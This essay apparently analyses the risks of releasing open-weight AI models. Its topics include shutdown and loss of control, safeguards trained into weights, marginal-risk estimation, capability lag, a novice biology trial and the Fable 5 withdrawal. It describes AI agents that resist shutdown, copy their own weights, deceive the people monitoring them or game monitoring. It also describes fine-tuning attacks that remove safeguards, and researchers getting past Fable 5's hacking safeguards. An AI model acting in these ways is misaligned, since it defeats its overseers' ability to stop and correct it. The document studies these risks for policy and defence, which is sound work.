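Some people argue that releasing a model's weights weakens human oversight. If a closed model turned out to have a dangerous tendency, such as evading attempts to shut it down, its developer could stop every copy on its servers. With an open-weight model, every operator would have to stop their own copy, and some might refuse or never hear the warning. Other people might also have undone the alignment training meant to make the model act as its developer intends. An agent built on a closed model would have to steal the weights to set up a copy of itself elsewhere,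 whereas one built on an open-weight model could download them and would only need to find a powerful enough computer.

A developer cannot recall published weights. But the weights do nothing until someone runs them, and both the person running a copy and the owner of the data centre can turn it off. A model as large as Kimi K3 can run in relatively few places, so a government could stop many running copies with the help of hosting companies and data-centre owners. The claim that open-weight models cannot be shut down is therefore accurate about the files but too strong about the running systems. It will become more accurate as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models become more capable.

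The claim about alignment training rests on fine-tuning experiments. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This is strong evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that has lost its refusals tends to obey its operator more readily. To show that tampering raises the risk of loss of control, researchers would have to find that it makes models more likely to deceive their operators, resist being stopped or copy themselves without permission.

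In their framework, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the list of risks that open release makes worse. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that it increases this risk compared with closed release, and promise to add the risk if evidence appears. They cite no study to support this judgement, and a lack of evidence does not show that the risks are equal. Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, also publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the answer. Still, Tse and colleagues openly discuss several other dangers of open release, and they are right that nobody should treat a plausible mechanism as an observed effect.

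Tse and colleagues' position is hard to reconcile with other parts of their framework. They adopt an earlier framework's limits on unacceptable outcomes, including loss of control, and argue that open-weight models need a different margin of safety because most deployment controls stop working after release. They also list the ability to game post-deployment monitoring among the flaws that could spread from one open-weight model to many applications. A model that can deceive the people monitoring it is a central worry in discussions of loss of control, and Tse and colleagues say that a developer cannot make downstream users install a fix.

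The record of incidents gives Tse and colleagues some support. The escapes that caused the most alarm in 2026 involved closed models run by their own developers. People have so far directed the attacks that use open-weight models, and a Google threat researcher told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement. However, the closed models were generally more capable, and their developers had logs that showed what had happened. If an agent running on someone's private copy of an open-weight model escaped, the operator might not notice and would often have no duty to tell anyone. There may be few reports about open-weight models partly because few people are in a position to make them.

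For present models, the claim that open release increases loss of control is a reasonable prediction that nobody has tested well. Researchers could test part of it by measuring how often original and tampered versions of the same open-weight model resist shutdown or try to copy themselves in a sealed environment. Incident reports from hosting companies would help test the rest, since these companies run many copies and can see what those copies do.

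## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

The only safeguards sure to come with a downloaded model are those trained into its weights. The most common is training the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who download the model can remove this safeguard with little expertise or money. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive further training. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist later changes, or try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

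### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on an enormous collection of text. Developers find it very hard to remove that knowledge afterward. If a model never reads about a subject in pretraining, anyone who later wants it to know the subject has to teach it from the beginning, which takes more data and effort than reviving knowledge the model already has.

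In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit group EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with this material filtered out. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models are small by current standards; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights.

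Their filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that the researchers had a language model draw up from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, stay in. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, which removes the ones it rates as dangerous. Because the classifier reads so few documents, running it took only 0.83% of the computing power used to train the main model.

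The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They compared two versions of the filter. Both used the word list alone on the main training data and dropped every document it caught, about one in twelve, including many that were harmless. Only one version used the classifier, and only for the shorter final stage of training.

To see what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model that knows no biology can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing among the four answers scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered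 models did no better than chance.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading, general knowledge, and school and college biology. However, O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of the tests of harmless biology because those subjects overlap heavily with the material they had removed. These results therefore do not cover work such as vaccine research, where the filtered models may well be less useful. The researchers also acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

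The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not weaken the protection. This matters because companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents and could damage its safeguards without meaning to.

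The main limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous material that someone gives it. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When given the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. A user could supply dangerous material by pasting in a document, and an agent with a search tool could find it itself.

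O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document could read it, so the model adds little. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may find a technical paper and not understand it. The experiment does not show that a filtered model would understand such a paper either, since the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has directly tested whether a large model without knowledge of a field can search for and use its literature as well as a model with that knowledge.

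On a closed service, the same limit could be useful because the provider could train a model without the sensitive knowledge and then connect it to a restricted library for vetted researchers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what people connect to it.

Caution is also warranted because the models handled only text, had no training as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The same people designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and they say different attacks would probably recover more. But they published both the filtered and the unfiltered models, so others can test the result.

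### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that the company's researchers studied the worst that someone could make the model do and found that filtering its training data was ineffective.

The two results are hard to compare, because developers that filter their data rarely disclose how much they removed, how they chose it or how much computing power they spent. OpenAI may have used a lighter filter than O'Brien and colleagues did. Model size may also matter, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. A large model could learn dangerous facts from a few documents the filter missed, even if a small model would not. A capable model may work out some dangerous facts by combining harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as open questions.

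Another explanation is that filtering can remove narrow knowledge but not general skill. A fact about how a particular virus spreads appears in relatively few documents, and a developer can find and remove most of them. The ability to plan an experiment or spot an error in a procedure comes from a huge range of text, including textbooks, manuals and discussions of unrelated problems. A developer could not remove all of that without ruining the model. If a test mainly measures careful reasoning, or gives the model reference material to reason about, filtering will barely change the score.

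Studies of offensive language support part of this explanation. Maini et al. and Li et al. trained models on data from which they had removed toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models that had seen such text. Both groups suggested that a model may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien et al. think this applies to tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. They expect filtering to work better on scientific facts, which are precise and come from a small part of the data.

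They present this as a hypothesis, and it does not fully account for the evidence. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering a very specialised scientific topic failed to give lasting protection, although such a topic seems to be the narrowest kind of knowledge. They conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. One possible reason is that a model can fill a small gap using what it knows about neighbouring subjects. If so, the most durable filters will also remove the largest amount of legitimate knowledge.

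Filtering training data also has practical drawbacks. It has to happen before training, so it cannot help with models that already exist. The developer may discover only after a long and expensive training run that the filter missed something, and may then have to start again. The data comes in many languages, and a list of English terms will not catch a dangerous document in Russian.

### Training a model to resist later changes

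A developer can also try to make a model's refusals harder to train away. During training, the developer simulates an attack by copying the model and briefly fine-tuning the copy towards harmful behaviour. The developer measures how far the copy's safeguards have weakened, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would weaken its safeguards less. The developer repeats this many times, while training the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful. The developer hopes that retraining the finished model for harmful behaviour will be slow and difficult.

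Researchers often claim that the defences they design withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams tried to break the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. A designer usually trains against a few kinds of attack and tests against similar ones, but an attacker can use a different kind or change the settings.

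*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to make these claims comparable by testing 21 open-weight models in the same way. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had already strengthened against tampering. The team tampered with each model in nine ways and searched for the most damaging settings for each. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied in specific and convincing detail. They excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal.

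Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. In the worst case, the unprotected Llama model scored 0.88, and one of the strengthened versions scored 0.87. TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the TAR version answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

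The team also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of them cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, and tampering still produced harmful answers. In early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, tampering worked about as well as on the smaller ones, so greater size does not seem to protect a model.

The defences did better when the team weakened the attack to at most 64 steps on mostly harmless data. With its settings tuned, a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it lowered a Llama model's score only to 0.41. The weakened attack is closer to a company fine-tuning a model on customer messages that include a few bad examples. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also erode a model's safeguards. Resistant training may therefore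 be worth using against accidental damage to safeguards, even though it does not stop a determined attacker.

Hossain and colleagues measured whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether its instructions would work. A model trained on filtered data might comply just as readily but give useless advice. Their results are strong evidence against relying on trained refusals, but the study did not test data filtering, so it provides little evidence about the approach in *Deep Ignorance*.

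### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. They appeal to developers because they cost far less than training a new model and can deal with a danger discovered late. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one such method, circuit breaking. Circuit breaking needs one set of texts on the subject the model should lose and another on subjects it should keep. The developer records the model's activations for both sets, then trains a small set of additional weights to scramble the activations for the first set and leave those for the second unchanged.

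Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology soon made it ineffective. Casper and colleagues say that attackers have consistently undone unlearning within dozens of steps.

The likely reason is that these methods block the model's access to the knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of changes over a model's existing abilities without removing them. A little more training can then bring an old ability back. A filtered model has no such ability to restore, which would explain why much more training had so little effect on it.

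Circuit breaking can still be useful when combined with filtering. The main weakness of filtering alone was that models could still answer questions using a biology summary included in the prompt, and adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this. The combination also held up better against some hostile prompts. It failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary, as did every other defence they tested.

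O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace dangerous knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then trained new models on the result. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

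*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues that it is far too early to dismiss unlearning and tamper-resistant designs, and calls for more investment in them. They are right that the field is young, and nobody has proved that a durable method is impossible. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during pretraining, and against a wider range of attacks. These are good reasons to fund research, but they do not justify releasing a dangerous model now on the assumption that such a defence will hold.

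The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) also describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, and tamper-resistant unlearning as still a research goal. Stephen Casper, who also worked on *TamperBench*, was a lead author of both the Consensus and *Deep Ignorance*, so the Consensus is not fully independent support for that paper. But more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, so the judgement is not his alone.

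### How much resistance is enough

Enough fine-tuning can undo any built-in safeguard, so a developer can only make misuse slower and more expensive. The number of training steps is a poor measure of the time and money required. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which many companies and universities could easily afford.

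O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data would be a bigger obstacle. The biology texts they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and that material was fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material of the same quantity and quality would probably require experts. Such experts need the model's help less, so the obstacle is most useful against non-experts.

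But only one person has to overcome the filtering. Tse and colleagues warn that people can pass a maliciously fine-tuned version on to many others. A well-funded group could do the difficult retraining and publish the result, and a novice could then download it. Filtering therefore protects best when few people have both the means to restore the missing knowledge and a reason to share the retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands how much effort someone would have to put into dangerous data for the retraining to work.

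### Reduced hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

In late 2026, two large Chinese developers used data filtering to limit their models' hacking ability. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and cyber-related tasks from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. Moonshot said it kept general programming skills.

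Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. The filtering roughly doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company can meet that aim and still give attackers a better downloadable model than they had before, as long as a stronger closed model exists.

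Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company restricted the model's security training to defensive uses such as finding and fixing flaws. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Tencent said its own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software, and that it could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. The company promised to publish the weights and a report on its safety tests later. It had already published the weights of an early version, according to its *Hy4 Preview* model card. Any restrictions Tencent added after that version do not apply to those copies.

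The evidence for both reductions comes from the companies themselves. The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's results, and Tencent relied on its own staff. Both companies had a reason to advertise that their models were worse at hacking, since China's government had just proposed export controls on AI tools for cyberattacks. Their claims may still be true, but this incentive makes outside testing more important.

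Publishing the weights would let outsiders measure how well K3.1 Pro can hack, but not how much difference the filtering made. For that they would need the unfiltered version, and publishing it would release the hacking skill the filtering was meant to remove. Moonshot could instead let a body such as UK AISI test both versions privately. The testers could also fine-tune the filtered version to see how quickly the missing skill returns, which Moonshot's comparison of two finished models cannot show. Few developers report tests of that kind. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer published the results of hostile fine-tuning done before release.

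Filtering is likely to work less well in cybersecurity than in biology. To repair a flaw, a defender has to find it and understand how someone could exploit it, just as an attacker does. Tencent left out material on testing systems for weaknesses, which security teams routinely do on their own networks. Casper and colleagues give hacking and defence as an example of abilities so closely connected that nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate them.

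Much hacking skill also comes from ordinary programming. Someone who understands how a program handles memory or checks a password can often see how it might fail. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found it had unintentionally included security content and flaw-finding tasks in its general training material. The company could remove the explicit examples, but it could not remove general knowledge of software without making the model poor at programming. This may be why K3.1 Pro kept so much of its score.

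A model can also make up for missing knowledge more easily in computing than in biology. It can run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds, while a biologist has to wait for a laboratory experiment. Biology models trained on filtered data could still use documents that researchers gave them. A hacking agent usually has tools and often an internet connection, so it may be able to find for itself the material that the developer left out of its training.

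Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method can eliminate a model's risks. Like Moonshot and Tencent, Alibaba reduced the offensive abilities of its latest flagship Qwen model, but it took the further precaution of keeping the weights private.

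## How much risk a release adds

Moonshot said it did not want Kimi K3.1 Pro to push hacking ability beyond what the strongest existing models have. This standard treats a release as acceptable if it adds little to what people can already do. Researchers call the added risk "marginal risk", which is the risk to society with the release minus the risk without it. A model can give dangerous help and still have a low marginal risk if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. It is hard to decide which other sources of help to count, and then to measure how much risk the release adds.

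### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. They tried it on the risk that attackers would use open-weight models to find software flaws.

The analyst starts by naming the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Cybersecurity risk" is too broad, because finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analyses. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker in more detail before they test a model, covering technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test that assumes an amateur working for a weekend provides little evidence about what a funded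 team could do in a year.

The next two steps describe how much of this harm already happens without the open-weight model and what already protects people from it. Attackers had automated tools for finding software flaws long before language models existed. Defenders run similar tools on their own software, protect it in several layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence that the open-weight model increases the risk. In the fifth, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps with the same model. In the last step, the analyst states the assumptions behind the answer, for example that defenders will continue to have better tools than attackers.

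Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in this case. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open-weight models to automate the search for software flaws. They also checked seven earlier studies of various kinds of misuse against their six steps for assessing risk and found six of the studies incomplete. They considered those six insufficient to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

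Several of the authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But their method does not favour release, and it led them to a much more worrying conclusion about sexual imagery. The low rating's age is a bigger problem. Since early 2024, open-weight models have exploited some known browser flaws in tests, and the Vapor Panda hackers have run most of their agents on a DeepSeek model. An analyst repeating the exercise today would have to redo it from the third or fourth step.

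Kapoor and colleagues say that their method for assessing added risk cannot determine whether to release a model. It does not compare that risk with the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### One release compared with three baselines

An example with invented numbers shows how much the added risk from a release depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose 10,000 people a year each try once to break into a small company's network. With web search alone, 1% succeed, and with the best open-weight model already available, 1.8% do. A developer wants to publish a new open-weight model that would raise the rate to 2%.

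There is also a more capable closed model that would raise the success rate to 3%, but its safeguards block seven in ten attackers, who go back to web search. The 3,000 who get through carry out 90 successful attacks and the other 7,000 carry out 70, for a total of 160.

| What attackers would use without the release | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Added by the release |
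|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| The best existing open-weight model | 180 | 200 | 20 |
| The guarded closed model | 160 | 200 | 40 |

A critic could say that the new model doubles the number of successful attacks, and the developer could say that it adds 11%, and both would be right because they are using different baselines. Comparing the model with web search measures what AI as a whole has added, which matters to a government planning its defences. Comparing it with the best existing open-weight model is the fairest measure of this one release, because attackers will still have the older model whatever the developer decides. Comparing it with a closed model helps a developer choose between publishing the weights and selling access.

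The last comparison depends heavily on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If they stopped only three attackers in ten, the closed model would lead to 240 successful attacks, 40 more than the new open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn analysts not to assume that a closed release is safe.

The example also assumes that the number of attackers stays the same. If the new model's convenience led 2,000 more people to try, the release would add 60 successful attacks instead of 20, bringing the total from 180 to 240. Test scores cannot show this effect because they measure what a model can do, not how many people will want to use it.

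### How small additions accumulate

Suppose four more developers follow with slightly better open-weight models, and each compares its model with the best one already available.

| Release | Successful attacks a year | Added to the previous total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 180 | – | – |
| First | 200 | 20 | 11% |
| Second | 220 | 20 | 10% |
| Third | 240 | 20 | 9% |
| Fourth | 260 | 20 | 8% |
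| Fifth | 280 | 20 | 8% |

If every developer followed a rule that allowed increases of up to 15%, all five releases would pass, and each would look a little safer than the one before. Together they would raise the number of successful attacks by 56%, from 180 to 280, an increase the rule would have blocked if one developer had attempted it in a single release. Each release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

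One remedy is to limit the total as well as the increase. A limit of 250 attacks would allow the first three releases but not the fourth. The fourth developer could fairly complain that its model added no more risk than the earlier ones. The limit would also have little effect if only some developers accepted it.

Better defences can offset part of the growth. If companies improved their security enough to stop a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the final total would be 210 instead of 280, which removes most of the increase from the original 180. Whether accumulation is dangerous therefore depends on how fast defences improve relative to models.

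### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published an unusually thorough estimate of marginal risk when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all from OpenAI, examined how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed the attacker had good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

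The researchers took the role of this attacker. They trained gpt-oss further so that it almost never refused harmful requests, and made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking. They did not release either version. They compared both with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

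The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in the company's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
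|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 |
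| Professional-level hacking exercises | Lower | No comparison |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Neither succeeded | No comparison |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability people could already get from downloadable models, but would not significantly advance it. This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. The modified model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Extra training on hacking barely helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

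The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the most dangerous versions of those models would probably have scored higher than the table suggests. That makes the conclusion about biology more convincing. But the researchers had limited training data and gave gpt-oss fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might have made it more capable than they did. The hacking tests showed that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but they included no other open-weight model, so they cannot show how much gpt-oss added to the hacking ability people could already download.

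According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), outside reviewers SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations on an early draft of the study. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

The model card also shows how the baseline can change during a study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, OpenAI added both models to the comparison and found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss in biology. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen because two other companies had published their weights first.

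Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach high or critical levels of risk even if no single release clearly increased the risk. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

Later accounts of the study do not always match it. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on practical biology knowledge, but in the study the modified version scored one point above o3. In the model card, o3 ranks first on that test, but the card covers the final release, and the study used a slightly earlier version. A difference of about one point means little, since some of the tests have margins of error of several points.

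### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of a release also depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier used the same index to estimate a lag of three months.

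The lag is longer for some abilities. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result from October, when GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag has shortened since 2024, when Epoch's estimates ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

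An open-weight model's lag is how much earlier a closed model first scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026 that uses a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was, not how long open-weight models would take to reach 60.

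Public tests may also make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the lag by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate it, because testers often run open-weight models through hosting companies whose setups may lower their scores. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own servers and still judged it about eight months behind, so hosting is unlikely to explain the whole lag.

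The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare for abilities that attackers cannot yet download. Tests of closed models show what open-weight models will probably be able to do within the year. Software companies with access to a stronger closed model can use it to find and fix flaws in their own products. The lag helps more against some threats than others. Half a year is long enough to repair a web browser and send the update to most users, but much too short to replace a hospital's old equipment or develop a new vaccine.

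With a lag of this length, keeping the most capable models closed keeps dangerous abilities out of criminals' hands for less than a year, unless open-weight developers hold back too. Open-weight models can also add risk even if closed models can already do more. When an open-weight model catches up a few months later, attackers can have the same ability without the closed model's filters and monitoring.

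### A laboratory trial with novices

Test scores are only a rough guide to harm, especially in biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A randomised trial from the same year measured the effect of such help more directly.

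For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

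Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure, so AI made no detectable difference. It may have helped with some parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

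Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

The trial was too small to settle the question even for the models it tested. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because so many fewer people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

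The results are even weaker evidence about the models of 2026, because most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out. The AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Many participants also used AI in a limited way. In the AI group, 40% never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with more experience using AI might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

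The models in the trial were closed, but without their filters they were a reasonable stand-in for open-weight models of similar ability. If open-weight models lagged closed ones by around half a year, people could download such models by about the end of 2025. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about the risk of novices using those models, compared with web search. It did not test trained biologists, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

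### Synthetic sexual abuse imagery

The best-documented added harm comes from image generators, which are often much smaller than the models in the gpt-oss study. Casper and colleagues find that modified open-weight models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their finding is based partly on 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet.

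Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to a related harm, sexual images made of people without their consent. The risk was already serious before open-weight models. People had long used photo-editing software to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them, depicting women, with older AI techniques. Open-weight models increased the risk considerably because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned models with others who had no technical skill.

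This case is clearer than biology or hacking because making the image is itself a harm. The user doesn't first have to do laboratory work or get past a network's defenses. Investigators can also find the images and sometimes identify the tools that produced them. The evidence that the harm is real is still stronger than the evidence of how large it is. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on how common and severe such abuse is remain limited.

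Defence is difficult because many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so nobody can realistically take them out of circulation. Kapoor and colleagues think authorities and websites can still act against versions adapted specifically for abuse, and against the images themselves. Social media companies, for instance, can work together to remove known images, though people can still share them through encrypted or anonymous channels.

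Safer new models will not end the abuse, because the old ones will keep working. The old models also make new releases look harmless, since a company that publishes another image generator today can truthfully say it adds little to what abusers already have from earlier releases.

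## Whether independent copies help defenders and limit concentrated power

Old image generators still work because nobody can take them back, and the same permanence protects people who use open-weight models for good purposes. A company with its own copy of a model and the hardware to run it can keep using it if a supplier raises prices, changes its rules or closes accounts, or if the supplier's government orders a shutdown. This protection began to matter in practice in June 2026, when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models.

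### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, and a small group of trusted security partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

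The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight family. If these tests are right, the order did little to keep the abilities in the Amazon report away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. It cites CAISI's support for the strength of its safeguards, but not for the comparison with other models.

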